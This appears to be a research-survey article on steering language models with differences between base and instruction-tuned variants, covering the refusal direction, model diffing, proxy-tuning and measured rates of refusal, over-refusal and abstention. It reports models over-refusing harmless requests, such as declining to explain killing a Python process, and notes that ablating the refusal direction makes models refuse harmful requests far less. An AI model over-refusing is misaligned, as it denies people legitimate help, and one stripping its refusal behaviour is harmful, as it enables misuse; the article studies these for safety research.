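# Steering larger language models with behavioural differences between model variants

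## What a steering direction is and how two model variants can supply one

Steering a language model means changing its behaviour while it runs by adding numbers to its internal computations, without changing its weights (the parameters learned in training) or the user's prompt. Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Activations*, class it as a third way of adapting a model, alongside prompting and fine-tuning, which changes the weights. An operator can switch steering off at once, unlike fine-tuning.

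The added numbers can come from comparing model variants, which are related models that differ in size or fine-tuning. A base model has only learned to predict text. An instruction-tuned model is a base model trained further to follow instructions and, usually, to refuse harmful ones. The two answer a dangerous or doubtful question differently, and a researcher can compute that difference and add it to another model, including a larger one that never had the extra training. The model that supplies the difference is called the source model, and the model that receives it is called the target model.

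### From text to probabilities

A model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of typically a few thousand numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer adds two things to every vector: the output of an attention step, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and the output of a small network (an MLP) that works on each token separately. In the account that Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, give of this process, with h for the vector of one token on its way through one layer, the update is:

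h̃ = h + Attention(h and the vectors of earlier tokens)

h_next = h̃ + MLP(h̃)

A token's vector at a given layer is called its activation. Each layer adds to this vector rather than replacing it. To steer a model, a researcher adds one more vector, which is the same kind of change that every layer already makes.

After the last layer, a final matrix turns the activation at the last token into logits, one score for each token in the model's vocabulary. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. If s_k is the logit of token k, its probability is

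p_k = exp(s_k) / Σ_j exp(s_j)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Suppose only three tokens were possible as the first word of a reply, with invented logits of 2 for "Sure", 1 for "Sorry" and 0 for "The". Softmax gives them 67, 24 and 9 per cent. Add 2 to the score of "Sorry" and its probability goes up to 71 per cent. Add 2 to all three scores and nothing changes, because only the gaps between logits matter. The model then picks a token, attaches it to the text and runs again, so a push on the first word or two can settle what kind of answer follows.

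That leaves two places to intervene: the activations partway through, or the logits at the end.

### Directions and the steering formula

An activation with 4,000 numbers is a point in a space of 4,000 dimensions. Work on steering is based on the linear representation hypothesis, the assumption that models encode many high-level properties (sentiment, the language of a text, truthfulness) as directions in this space, so that moving the point along a direction produces more of the property. Ostermann and colleagues rely only on a weak form, in which the structure is approximately linear and stable enough to act on. They also warn that properties overlap, so steering one behaviour may disturb others.

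To find a direction, researchers most often take a difference in means, which *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes as a widely used estimator. They run the model on n examples that have the property and m examples that lack it, record the activation at the same layer and token position each time, average each group, and subtract:

v = (1/n) Σ h(with the property) − (1/m) Σ h(without it)

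The subtraction cancels whatever is equally present in both groups and leaves in v whatever differs between them, including differences that nobody intended. These unintended differences cause most of the problems with steering directions. One remedy is to match the examples closely. In *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026), each pair consists of the same multiple-choice question followed by two different answer letters, only one of which shows the behaviour, so the two examples differ in little besides the behaviour.

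Steering then adds the vector to the activations during generation:

h' = h + αv

The number α is the steering strength. A positive α pushes the model towards the behaviour and a negative one pushes it away. When v is a raw difference in means, α = 1 moves an activation at the second group's average exactly to the first group's average, and larger values overshoot it. Moving the activation doesn't guarantee that the behaviour follows, and *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) notes earlier findings that steering vectors are sometimes unreliable.

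### The refusal direction

Arditi and colleagues introduced the refusal direction in the form used since. They ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions through an instruction-tuned model and read the activations at the template tokens, the fixed markers between the user's request and the reply. For each layer and template position, they subtracted the average activation on the harmless set from the average on the harmful set to get a candidate direction. They kept the candidate that controlled refusal best on 32 further prompts of each kind while changing the model's other behaviour least.

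They did this for 13 open chat models of 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Adding the vector at the layer it came from, at all token positions, made the models refuse harmless requests that they would normally answer. When a user asked for three benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B declined, saying that yoga can be dangerous. They identified refusals by searching for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry", a method that does not check whether the rest of the reply makes sense. Removing the direction made the models refuse harmful requests far less often.

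Whether a single direction is the right description of refusal is less settled. *Controlling Refusal Behavior of LLMs via Stiefel-Constrained Rotation Steering* (2026) lists later proposals that measure the direction from a non-zero reference point or give refusal several dimensions. Arditi and colleagues named the "refusal direction" for what the vector does, and conceded that it might represent "harm" or "danger".

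### Two sets of prompts through one model

The refusal direction is the standard example of the first kind of contrast, in which the model stays fixed and the text changes. Anything the model does on every prompt, such as its general tone or its habit of answering in a chat format, is the same on both sides of the contrast and cancels out.

The remaining difference includes everything that distinguishes the harmful prompts from the harmless ones. The model refuses the harmful prompts, but they also differ in wording and in topic, with weapons and fraud in one set and recipes and essays in the other. Descriptions of the method obscure this. *AlphaSteer* (2025) defines the refusal direction as the difference between prompts that trigger refusal and prompts that trigger compliance, whereas Arditi and colleagues sorted their prompts by whether the request was harmful. For a well-behaved chat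 model, the two ways of sorting give nearly the same groups, so an ordinary prompt set cannot separate refusal from harmfulness.

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) distinguished harmfulness from refusal by examining harmful requests that a model accepted and harmless ones that it refused. Activations grouped by whether the request was harmful at the last token of the user's request, and by whether the model went on to refuse at the last template token. The difference in means at each position gave a separate vector, and on Llama 2 the two vectors had an average cosine similarity of about 0.1 (1 means the same direction, 0 means a right angle). Yet both produced refusals of harmless requests. On Llama 3 the harmfulness direction reached a refusal rate of 94 per cent at its best layer and the refusal direction 100 per cent, though the harmfulness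 direction did much worse on Qwen2 and Llama 2.

So a rise in refusals is not enough to tell whether a vector carries harmfulness or refusal. Zhao and colleagues added a question to each request, asking whether it could cause harm, and allowed only "Certainly" or "No" as answers. Steering harmless requests along the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction left it at "No". This is good evidence that the directions differ, but weaker evidence that the refusal direction contains no harmfulness, since a push towards refusal would also favour a word like "No". Still, Arditi and colleagues took their activations from the template tokens, where Zhao and colleagues found refusal, so the name "refusal direction", which Arditi and colleagues worried about, probably fits fairly well.

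### The same prompts through two models

The second kind of contrast keeps the text fixed and changes the model. Comparing two models in this way, often a model and its own fine-tuned version, goes by the name of model diffing. Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, give a clear version of it. They feed identical prompts to an original model and to a fine-tuned copy and subtract the activations token by token at the same layer:

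v = average over prompts of [h_tuned(prompt) − h_original(prompt)]

Averaging over the tokens within each prompt first ensures that a long prompt counts no more than a short one. The calculation again subtracts one average from another, but here the prompts' topic and wording, and whatever both models make of them, contribute to both averages. The subtraction reduces these shared contributions and keeps the change that fine-tuning made. Cao and colleagues state explicitly that nothing in the formula ties this change to a particular behaviour, so that link has to be tested separately.

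The change can carry both the topic and the format of the training data, even when it is measured on unrelated text. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) took models with narrow fine-tuning, ran each one and its original on 10,000 samples of web text, and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens. Adding the result to the fine-tuned model's activations made it write about the subject of its training. A model fine-tuned to like cats answered a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist by talking about cats and coffee. Another, fine-tuned on documents with false facts about baking, produced something like a baking manual.

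The same study suggests that these traces may be a form of overfitting. Mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning data mostly removed them, and the study cautions that narrow fine-tunes may be poor stand-ins for the broad training that produces a chat model. The cat example is therefore weak evidence about how a base model differs from its instruction-tuned version.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence for that in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, which compares Gemma 2 2B before and after chat training. They used a crosscoder, a tool that learns one dictionary of features for the activations of both models and shows which features matter in only one of them. Several of the features specific to the chat model were for refusal, with different triggers. One responded to requests for harmful instructions, another to stereotypes about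 groups of people. Other chat-specific features responded to questions about the model's own feelings, false statements by the user, requests for a summary, jokes and the length of answer requested. About 40 per cent of the chat-only features were active mainly on template tokens. The chat model's activations were also larger overall. The study covered only the middle layer of one small model, and the crosscoder missed a good part of the behavioural difference, so the list is surely incomplete. Even so, it is enough to show that "instruction-tuned minus base" includes a persona and a set of conversational habits as well as refusal.

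How much refusal the average difference contains will depend on the prompts, even though both models see the same ones, because an instruction-tuned model does not refuse everything. If the prompts are all harmless, the difference should contain a good deal of chat style and very little refusal, whereas all-harmful prompts should increase the share of refusal. The difference also depends on token position. Minder and colleagues found that the gap between the two models' predictions was more than three times as large over the first nine tokens of a reply as over the whole reply.

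A direction from two prompt sets may mix refusal with recognition of a dangerous topic, while a direction from two models may include everything else the fine-tuning taught. With two models, it is also unclear whether the base model already had its own refusal direction.

### Why size matters

Cao and colleagues could usefully subtract one model's activations from the other's because the models were the same size and one began as a copy of the other. Equal size gives vectors of equal length, and the shared starting point means that the 500th number in one vector still plays roughly the same role as the 500th number in the other. Subtraction would also be possible between two models of equal width that started from different random weights, but the result would be close to meaningless.

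A larger target model breaks the first condition, because a vector of 2,000 numbers cannot be added to one of 4,000. The larger model usually has more layers too, so it is not obvious which layer corresponds to which. One solution is to work on the logits. Their number depends on the vocabulary, not the model's width, so two models with the same vocabulary have matching logits at any size. *Tuning Language Models by Proxy* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2024) uses this to add a small pair's logit offset, the token-by-token difference between their logits, to a large model's logits. The other solution is to learn a translation between the two activation spaces. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (Bello, Das and colleagues, 2025) does this from Gemma 2B to Gemma 9B with an affine map (a matrix multiplication followed by the addition of a fixed vector).

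A logit offset of this sort comes from comparing two models on the same text, while most of the directions that researchers have mapped from small models to large ones come from comparing two sets of prompts in one model. Success with one method is therefore not necessarily evidence that the other will work.

On either route, the work falls into four steps:

1. Measure the difference in behaviour. This means counting how often each variant refuses harmful requests, how often it refuses harmless ones (over-refusal), and how often it declines because the answer is unknown or uncertain (abstention).
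2. Extract the difference from the source, as a logit offset or as a steering vector.
3. Carry it over to the larger model, through a shared vocabulary or a learned map.
4. Apply it at a chosen strength and check what the larger model then does, where possible against a native direction, one extracted from the target model itself.

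## How refusal and caution vary with model size and fine-tuning

Two model variants can supply a steering direction for caution only if one is more cautious than the other. Which one is more cautious may depend on whether caution means refusal of harmful requests, over-refusal or abstention. A model that often does one of these may rarely do another, and a single refusal rate can mix all three.

### Measuring refusal, over-refusal and abstention

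Researchers measure refusal by sending a model a fixed set of harmful requests and counting how many it declines. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent 200 harmful prompts to each of 16 models. The models declined 77 per cent of the time, complied fully 17 per cent of the time and partly 4 per cent, and safety filters blocked the remaining 2 per cent. The models declined 95 per cent of requests about violent crimes but only 47 per cent of requests for specialised advice, so the same model can get different scores from prompt sets with different mixes of topics.

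Other researchers count harmful answers instead. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, audited 21 open instruction-tuned models and had a second language model, the judge, label each reply as a refusal, safe compliance or unsafe compliance. They then calculated two rates:

over-refusal rate = P(refusal | harmless prompt)

harmful compliance rate = P(unsafe compliance | harmful prompt)

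The refusal rate and the harmful compliance rate need not add up to 100%, because a model can also respond to a hateful prompt by correcting its premise, and the judge labels that reply as safe.

Tests of over-refusal use harmless prompts with alarming wording. XSTest, a set of matched safe and unsafe questions, includes one about how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a computer program. Llama 2 replied that it could not advise on killing any living being, "including a Python process".

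Across the 21 models, over-refusal and harmful compliance had almost no correlation (r = −0.03). On OR-Bench, a larger set of borderline prompts, Llama 3 8B refused 11 per cent of the harmless prompts and gave unsafe answers to 0.3 per cent of the harmful ones, while DeepSeek-R1 7B refused 0.3 per cent and gave unsafe answers to 30 per cent. Other models did not show this trade-off. Qwen 2.5 7B stayed below 1 per cent on both rates, and Airavata 7B, an Indian model, refused 41 per cent of the harmless prompts and still gave unsafe answers to 12 per cent of the harmful ones. A steering vector that raises refusals could make a model more like Llama or more like Airavata, so both rates need to be measured to tell which has happened.

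Measuring abstention requires questions that are safe but hard. In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) generated 5,000 short factual questions from Wikipedia pages. Their judge counted a reply as an abstention if the model declined because it lacked the knowledge or access to the information, or was uncertain. They call the abstention rate a "false refusal rate" because the answers were probably in the training data, but other researchers use "false refusal" to mean over-refusal. The abstention rate should be reported with the share of attempted answers that are wrong. Llama 3.1 8B abstained on 83 per cent of the questions and got 48 per cent of its attempts wrong.

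Bang and colleagues tested what models do when no answer exists by asking about invented animals, medicines, shops and products, and counting how often a model described them as real. Gemma models declined every question about an invented medicine, but they also declined questions about real medicines. They therefore appeared to recognise the limits of their knowledge when they were following a policy against giving medical information, which belongs with the safety refusals.

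A model may also have reason to abstain when the documents it is given are faulty. *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) took answerable questions with supporting text and altered them so that the text was, for instance, contradictory or missing a key fact. Mild alterations left the question answerable, and the model was supposed to answer it. On the single-document version, GPT-4o answered only 4.3 per cent of the questions it should have declined, but it also declined over 60 per cent of the answerable ones.

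### How the judge and the prompts change the result

The easiest way to count refusals is to search for stock phrases, as Arditi and colleagues did, but this works only if models keep using those phrases. Li and colleagues found that OpenAI and Anthropic models released in early 2024 apologised in more than 90 per cent of their refusals, and that by early 2026 the figure had fallen to between 0 and 4 per cent. A search for "I'm sorry" would miss nearly all refusals from the newer models. A search for "I can't" would do better, because about 90 per cent of refusals across the 16 models studied still rejected the request explicitly.

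A language model used as a judge can handle varied wording, but it still has to decide how to classify borderline replies. Al Hasan and Biswas ran two judges, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 32B, over the same replies. Their results correlated at 0.990 on over-refusal but only 0.356 on harmful compliance, where the rate for Llama 3.1 8B was 0.11 per cent under one judge and 1.12 per cent under the other. Most of the disagreements involved replies with disclaimers or indirect help. One of the researchers reviewed 50 disagreements and agreed with the Llama judge in 47 and the Qwen judge in 41. Those counts cannot both be right if the judges really gave different labels in all 50 cases, so the review does not settle which judge was more accurate.

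Partial answers cause a similar problem for over-refusal. *FalseReject* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested 29 models on about 1,100 prompts that look harmful but are not, and reported two scores. The compliance rate excludes most partial answers, while the "useful safety rate" accepts a partial answer that gives safe information and omits the risky part. For the Phi-4 models, the two scores differ by 30 to 40 percentage points.

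The choice of prompts can matter even more. Zhang and colleagues tested the same models on five over-refusal sets and found average refusal rates from 6 per cent on OR-Bench to 40 per cent on their own set. They made their set difficult by keeping only prompts that at least one of several test models had refused, so the 40 per cent figure is weak evidence of how often models refuse in ordinary use. Changing the prompts can also reverse which of two models refuses more. In the audit, Airavata refused more harmless prompts than Llama 3 8B on OR-Bench (41 against 11 per cent) but fewer on XSTest (1.6 against 4.2 per cent).

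These effects are large enough to hide many differences between model variants, so a comparison of two variants, or of one model before and after steering, needs to use the same judge and prompts.

### Larger and smaller siblings

Zhang and colleagues found no consistent relation between size and over-refusal, either in the Llama 3 series from 1 to 405 billion parameters or in Qwen 2.5 from 0.5 to 32 billion. The most striking contrast is between Llama 3.2 1B, with a compliance rate of 78.43 per cent, and Llama 3.1 405B, with 56.28 per cent. Part of that gap comes from partial answers. By the useful safety rate, the small model refused outright 13 per cent of the time and the large one 25 per cent, a smaller gap but still the opposite of what one might expect from a more capable model. The two models come from different releases, so they differ in training as well as size.

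Results from the audit by Al Hasan and Biswas weakly suggest the opposite. On OR-Bench, over-refusal was 0.80 per cent for Qwen 2.5 7B, 0.17 per cent for the 32B model and 0.32 per cent for the 72B model, so all three rarely over-refused. Harmful compliance fell from 30 per cent in the 7B version of DeepSeek-R1 to 16 per cent in the 32B version. Between Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B, harmful compliance rose from 0.5 to 4.4 per cent and over-refusal fell from 3.7 to 0.3 per cent, but these models again differ in release as well as size.

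Bang and colleagues conclude that larger models generally abstain less than smaller models in the same family, but their figures, rounded in the table below, contain several exceptions.

| Models, smallest first | Abstained on answerable questions (%) | Treated invented things as real (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, 70B, 405B | 83, 52, 57 | 13, 24, 7 |
| Gemma 2 9B, 27B | 23, 19 | 40, 41 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, 14B | 14, 16 | 49, 30 |
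| Mistral 7B, Nemo | 8, 1 | 86, 83 |

The answerable questions are a poor test of whether size itself makes a model less cautious. A larger model can usually answer more of them correctly, so it should abstain less often. Llama 3.1 8B answered 9 per cent of all the questions correctly and the 70B version 30 per cent. No model has any information about an invented shop, so the right-hand column is a better measure of caution. By that measure, the 70B Llama was less cautious than the 8B model, and the 405B model was more cautious than either. The larger Qwen was clearly more cautious than the smaller one, while size made almost no difference for Gemma.

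Muhamed and colleagues tested whether model size affects how well models decline to answer when given faulty documents. They used Llama 3.1 at 8 and 70 billion parameters, Qwen 1.5 from 0.5 to 72 billion and OLMo 2 from 1 to 32 billion. They conclude that scale does not improve performance, and that the ability to decline when appropriate develops independently of the ability to answer correctly.

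Size does not reliably change the wording of refusals either. Li and colleagues compared how often refusals included features such as apologies, moral criticism and offers of other help. Llama 3.1 8B and 70B were effectively the same on this measure. They differed by an average of 2.4 percentage points per feature, less than the 3.4-point change when the researchers repeated the collection with a partly new set of prompts. But Qwen3 8B and 32B differed by 8.7 points on average, and the share of refusals with an apology rose from 14 per cent in the smaller model to 61 per cent in the larger.

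Most of these comparisons involve models from 2024 or early 2025, several generations behind the strongest systems of late 2026, so the rates are not a reliable description of current products. The rates are more useful for judging steering research, much of which uses the same Llama, Qwen and Gemma families.

### The same base model with different training

Models from the same family usually differ in more than size, because developers may change the training data or the number of training stages between them. Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem in a second experiment by fine-tuning base models of different sizes on the same kinds of data. One was a sample of Tulu-3, a general collection of instructions and answers, and the other was a sample of OpenThoughts, a collection of worked reasoning examples written by DeepSeek-R1. The table below shows the share of FalseReject's harmless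 prompts that each model refused outright, and the share of AdvBench's harmful prompts that it refused or answered safely.

| Base model | Training data | Harmless prompts refused (%) | Harmful prompts handled safely (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | Tulu-3 | 30 | 99 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Tulu-3 | 34 | 100 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Tulu-3 | 34 | 99 |
| Llama 3 8B | Tulu-3 | 43 | 100 |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | OpenThoughts | 29 | 67 |
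| Qwen 2.5 7B | OpenThoughts | 3 | 32 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | OpenThoughts | 12 | 43 |
| Llama 3 8B | OpenThoughts | 3 | 17 |

With Tulu-3, the larger model in each family over-refused somewhat more than the smaller one. With OpenThoughts, the larger model over-refused much less and gave many more unsafe answers. The increase in over-refusal under Tulu-3 is less certain than the decrease under OpenThoughts, because the Qwen gap is small and the two Llamas come from different releases. Even so, the experiment suggests that the conflicting results on size may arise because a larger model takes on more of whatever policy its training data contains, whether cautious or permissive.

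Zhang and colleagues changed the policy by adding only 1,300 examples in which the answer separates the safe reading of a prompt from the unsafe one. For Llama 3 8B with Tulu-3, outright refusal of the harmless prompts fell from 43 to 1 per cent, with no loss of safety on AdvBench. With OpenThoughts, the share of harmful prompts that the model handled safely rose from 17 to 100 per cent. Over-refusal fell this much partly because the training and test prompts came from the same generator. On a hard subset of OR-Bench, outright refusals fell only from 55 to 35 per cent.

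Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, changed only the wording of the safe answers. They fine-tuned base models on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 harmful ones. The standard answer to a harmful request was a stock statement ("I'm sorry, but I cannot…") followed by a reason. Other versions used the same requests but kept only the statement or only the reason.

With the standard answers, Llama 3.1 8B then answered 39 per cent of the safe XSTest prompts. With the reasons alone, it answered 71 per cent. Compliance with harmful requests stayed at 2 per cent on AdvBench but rose from 2 to 6 per cent on a second set, MaliciousInstruct, so the model may have become slightly less safe. Mistral 7B showed the same pattern, with 49 and 75 per cent on XSTest. Reasons that named the specific danger in the request worked better than general ones and raised Llama's figure to 80 per cent.

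When Kim and Kim moved the stock refusal statement from the start of the answer to the end, Llama's compliance on safe prompts rose from 39 to 60 per cent. They argue that a fixed opening teaches the model to link refusal with surface features of the prompt, such as the word "kill". In support of this, they replaced the refusal before every reason with "Thank you for asking!", and compliance was still only 44 per cent. Using fifteen different refusal statements instead of one raised compliance to 55 per cent. Much of the lost compliance therefore seems to come from repeating the same words, regardless of their meaning.

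They also tested the link with individual words by adding the refusal statement only to training answers whose prompts contained one chosen word. The results were mixed. When the word was "shoot", compliance fell from 88 to 72 per cent on safe prompts containing it and barely changed on those containing the other words. But compliance on safe prompts about money fell from 60 to 42 per cent when the chosen word was "drug" or "kill". It fell only slightly further, to 36 per cent, when the word was "money".

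These experiments compare two fine-tuned versions of one base model, so they isolate the effect of the training data well. They also show that two instruction-tuned models can refuse harmful requests at nearly the same rate and still have learned quite different behaviours.

### How far a family shares a policy

Al Hasan and Biswas report that models from the same developer are more alike in how cautious they are than models from different developers, and they attribute this to each developer's training objectives. For example, three generations of Qwen at about 7 billion parameters refused between 2.7 and 3.3 per cent of the harmless prompts in ToxiGen, a set of statements about demographic groups. This similarity is what we would expect if training data decides how cautious a model is.

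Llama fits the claim less well. Al Hasan and Biswas point to a modest rise in over-refusal on ToxiGen from Llama 2 7B (6.6 per cent) to Llama 3.1 8B (8.6 per cent), but Llama 3 8B, released between them, refused 17.1 per cent. With so few generations in each family, the difference between Llama and Qwen was not statistically significant for either over-refusal (p = 0.07) or harmful compliance (p = 0.14). A model's family is a reasonable basis for a first guess about its caution, but not a substitute for measuring the particular release.

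Abstention rates support the same caution. Llama 3.1 70B abstained on 52 per cent of the answerable questions that Bang and colleagues asked, and Llama 3.3 70B abstained on 20 per cent. This 32-point drop between two releases of the same size is as large as the drop from Llama 3.1 8B to Llama 3.1 70B.

Small models from different families can have similar knowledge but differ widely in how often they decline to answer. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, asked three instruction-tuned models 784 factual questions, many of them about events after the models' training data ended. All three answered between 30 and 32 per cent correctly. Llama 3.2 3B did not correctly answer 487 of the questions about later events, and it declined 475 of those, or 97.5 per cent. Qwen3 1.7B declined only about a third of the later-event questions it did not answer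 correctly and invented answers to the rest. Gemma 2 2B fell between the two.

Llama was also the largest of the three, so the comparison does not fully separate the effects of training and size. But training is a likely cause. Llama 3's developers included a stage that teaches the model to decline questions it had answered confidently but incorrectly, and Kazei found nothing comparable in the published reports on Qwen3 and Gemma. Muhamed and colleagues, who compared versions of OLMo 2 with different alignment training, likewise conclude that training can improve a model's ability to decline when it should.

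Qwen abstained on 147 questions, all about later events, and nearly all of them named a year. It got 156 questions about earlier facts wrong and declined none of them. It seems to have learned to decline questions that mention a recent date, rather than questions it can't answer correctly.

### Choosing a pair of models to compare

These results are a reason to use a pair of models that differ in fine-tuning rather than size. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, the large Qwen refused slightly more than the small one after one kind of training and much less after the other. When asked about invented things, Llama 3.1 70B abstained less than 8B, and 405B abstained more than 70B. Anyone using the difference between a large and a small model from the same family as a "caution" direction would have to determine its sign separately for each family and behaviour. The difference would also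 include everything else the larger model does better.

When comparing a base model with its fine-tuned version, the researcher knows that the training caused the difference, and can sometimes inspect or choose the training data. But if the model learned to refuse from examples that begin with stock phrases, as in the standard version of Kim and Kim's experiment, the difference probably includes over-refusal as well as refusal. This is a particular concern for methods that work on next-token scores, because the first word of a response largely determines whether the model refuses.

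A sensible source for refusal is therefore a fine-tuned model that scores low on both over-refusal and harmful compliance, such as Qwen 2.5 7B in the audit, rather than the model that refuses most. The same model may not be a good source for abstention, because it treated invented things as real about half the time. A Llama 3.1 or 3.2 model would be a more cautious source for that behaviour.

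## Adding a small model's fine-tuning shift to a larger model's token scores

When two models share a vocabulary, the most direct way to transfer fine-tuned behaviour from the smaller to the larger is to add the smaller model's logit shift from fine-tuning to the larger model's logits. Liu and colleagues call this proxy-tuning because the small model is fine-tuned in place of the large one. Unlike transfer through activations, it doesn't require choosing a layer or learning a map between the models.

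### Three models, one token at a time

Proxy-tuning runs a large base model, which is the target, alongside two small source models, one base and one fine-tuned. In their main experiments, Liu and colleagues steered the base versions of Llama 2 with 13 and 70 billion parameters, using the 7-billion-parameter base and chat versions as the source. Each new token takes four steps:

1. Give all three models the request and the reply so far.
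2. Read each model's logits for the next token.
3. Subtract the small base model's logits from the small tuned model's logits. The result is the logit offset.
4. Add the offset to the large base model's logits, apply softmax and pick a token.

With s for a model's logits, the formula is:

p(next token) = softmax[s_large base + α(s_small tuned − s_small base)]

Liu and colleagues left the steering strength α at 1 in their main experiments.

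The three models did not receive exactly the same text. The chat model was trained with special markers around the user's request, so Liu and colleagues added the markers for that model only. On TruthfulQA, a set of 817 often misleading questions, they also gave the chat model a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the request) that told it to be safe and not to share false information if it didn't know an answer. The offset on that test therefore mainly reflects fine-tuning, but it also reflects those instructions.

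### A worked example

Suppose a user asks for something dangerous, and only three words could open the reply. The logits below are invented.

| | "Sure" | "Sorry" | "Here" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large base model | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Small tuned model | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Small base model | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Offset (small tuned − small base) | −1 | 2 | 0 |
| Large base model + offset | 1 | 2 | 1 |

On its own, the large base model gives "Sorry" a probability of about 9 per cent and "Sure" 67 per cent. Adding the offset raises "Sorry" to 58 per cent. With α = 2, the scores become (0, 4, 1) and "Sorry" reaches about 94 per cent. With α = 0.5, it reaches only 27 per cent.

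The result still depends on the large model's own scores. The offset raises "Sorry" by 3 relative to "Sure", which puts "Sorry" ahead because the large model had scored "Sure" only 2 points higher. If "Sure" had led by 4, it would have stayed ahead.

The same arithmetic applies when the small tuned model mistakes a harmless request for a dangerous one. Its offset still pushes the large model towards refusal, and the large model avoids the mistake only if "Sure" has a big enough lead in its own scores. This could happen with Llama 2, which declined to explain how to kill a Python process.

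### The same sum as a difference in size

The three sets of logits can also be grouped another way:

s_small tuned + (s_large base − s_small base)

In the example, this is (0, 2, 0) + (1, 0, 1), which again gives (1, 2, 1). The calculation now starts from the small tuned model, which gives "Sorry" a probability of 79 per cent, and adds the change in scores from the small base model to the larger one. The larger base model scores "Sure" and "Here" higher than the small one does, so the probability of "Sorry" falls to 58 per cent.

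The part in brackets is the idea behind contrastive decoding, an earlier method that subtracts a small model's log-probabilities from a large model's to get more fluent and coherent text. Plain subtraction can give a high score to a token with a very low probability under both models. For example, if the probability is 0.001 under the large model and 0.00001 under the small one, the difference in log-probabilities is large. The version of contrastive decoding in *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2026) avoids this by excluding any token whose probability is far below that of the top candidate.

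Grouping the sum this way suggests that proxy-tuning will beat the small tuned model only on tasks where a larger base model has something to add. Liu and colleagues found that it added little when the small model was a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 with further training on Python code. On one programming test, that model scored 68.9 per cent alone, 65.7 per cent combined with the 13B base model, and 70.7 per cent combined with the 70B model. On a second programming test, both combinations did worse than the small code model alone. Liu and colleagues suggest that more general pretraining doesn't help a model that has already specialised.

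Refusal could turn out the same way. A larger base model may be better at recognising a dangerous request, but it has not been trained to decline one.

### What proxy-tuning did to Llama 2

Liu and colleagues compared the steered model with the small chat model, the large base model and the large model's official chat version. The table gives their results for the 70-billion-parameter target as percentages. AlpacaFarm is a set of open-ended instructions, scored by how often GPT-4 preferred the model's answer to an older OpenAI model's.

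| Test | Small tuned (7B) | Large base (70B) | Large base + offset | Large tuned (70B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm, answers preferred | 82.5 | 3.7 | 88.0 | 90.4 |
| Arithmetic word problems, correct | 23.0 | 9.6 | 32.0 | 51.8 |
| ToxiGen, toxic replies | 0.0 | 67.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice correct | 55.9 | 42.3 | 59.2 | 68.3 |
| TruthfulQA, written answers true and informative | 81.3 | 53.9 | 85.1 | 79.6 |

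The toxicity test comes closest to a test of refusal. Each prompt gives the model a list of hateful statements about a group of people to continue. The base models usually continued it, but the steered models produced toxic text only 0.1 per cent of the time at 13B and never at 70B. In one example, the steered 13B model replied that it could not agree with or promote such beliefs.

But a classifier scored only whether the reply was toxic, so a model that refused every request would also have scored zero. The AlpacaFarm result rules out refusal that extreme, but Liu and colleagues did not test whether the larger model refused harmless requests with alarming wording. The small chat model had also scored zero on its own, so the test couldn't show whether the larger model was any better at choosing which requests to decline.

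On TruthfulQA, the share of true written answers rose from 60.0 to 92.3 per cent at 70B and from 56.9 to 90.5 per cent at 13B. The official chat models scored lower, at 85.8 per cent for 70B and 87.3 per cent for 13B. Liu and colleagues think direct fine-tuning may damage some of a model's knowledge, while adding an offset to the token scores leaves its weights unchanged.

More cautious wording probably contributed too. Several of the words whose probability rose most in the 13B model belonged to phrases such as "I cannot provide", "There is no scientific" and "is a common myth". A reply that declines to answer can count as true but not as informative. Such replies can't account for much of the gain at α = 1, because more than 91 per cent of the steered models' answers were still informative.

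The effect of steering strength is better evidence that the offset makes the model more cautious. As Liu and colleagues raised the steering strength α from 0.2 to 2.0, the share of true answers kept rising, but the share of informative answers peaked at α = 0.4. They suggest that too much of the offset makes the model more likely to decline to answer. They didn't count abstentions separately, so the size of that effect is unknown.

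To summarise the results, they calculated how much of the gap between the large base model and the large chat model the offset had closed:

gap closed = (steered − large base) / (large tuned − large base)

The offset closed an average of 91 per cent of the gap at 13B and 88 per cent at 70B. These averages make the method look better than it is. At 70B, the offset closed only about 53 per cent of the gap in arithmetic, but about 121 per cent for written TruthfulQA answers, which pulled the average up.

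The starting point is also easy to beat, since a base model barely follows instructions. The steered 70B model closed about 70 per cent of the gap between the small and large chat models on AlpacaFarm, 31 per cent in arithmetic and 27 per cent on multiple-choice TruthfulQA. For anyone who already has the small chat model, these lower figures are a better guide to the benefit of adding the 70B model.

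This evidence is early and comes from one family of models released in 2023. It is good evidence that an offset can make a large base model behave like a chat model, but much weaker evidence about how well the resulting model refuses.

### Fine-tuning as a reward

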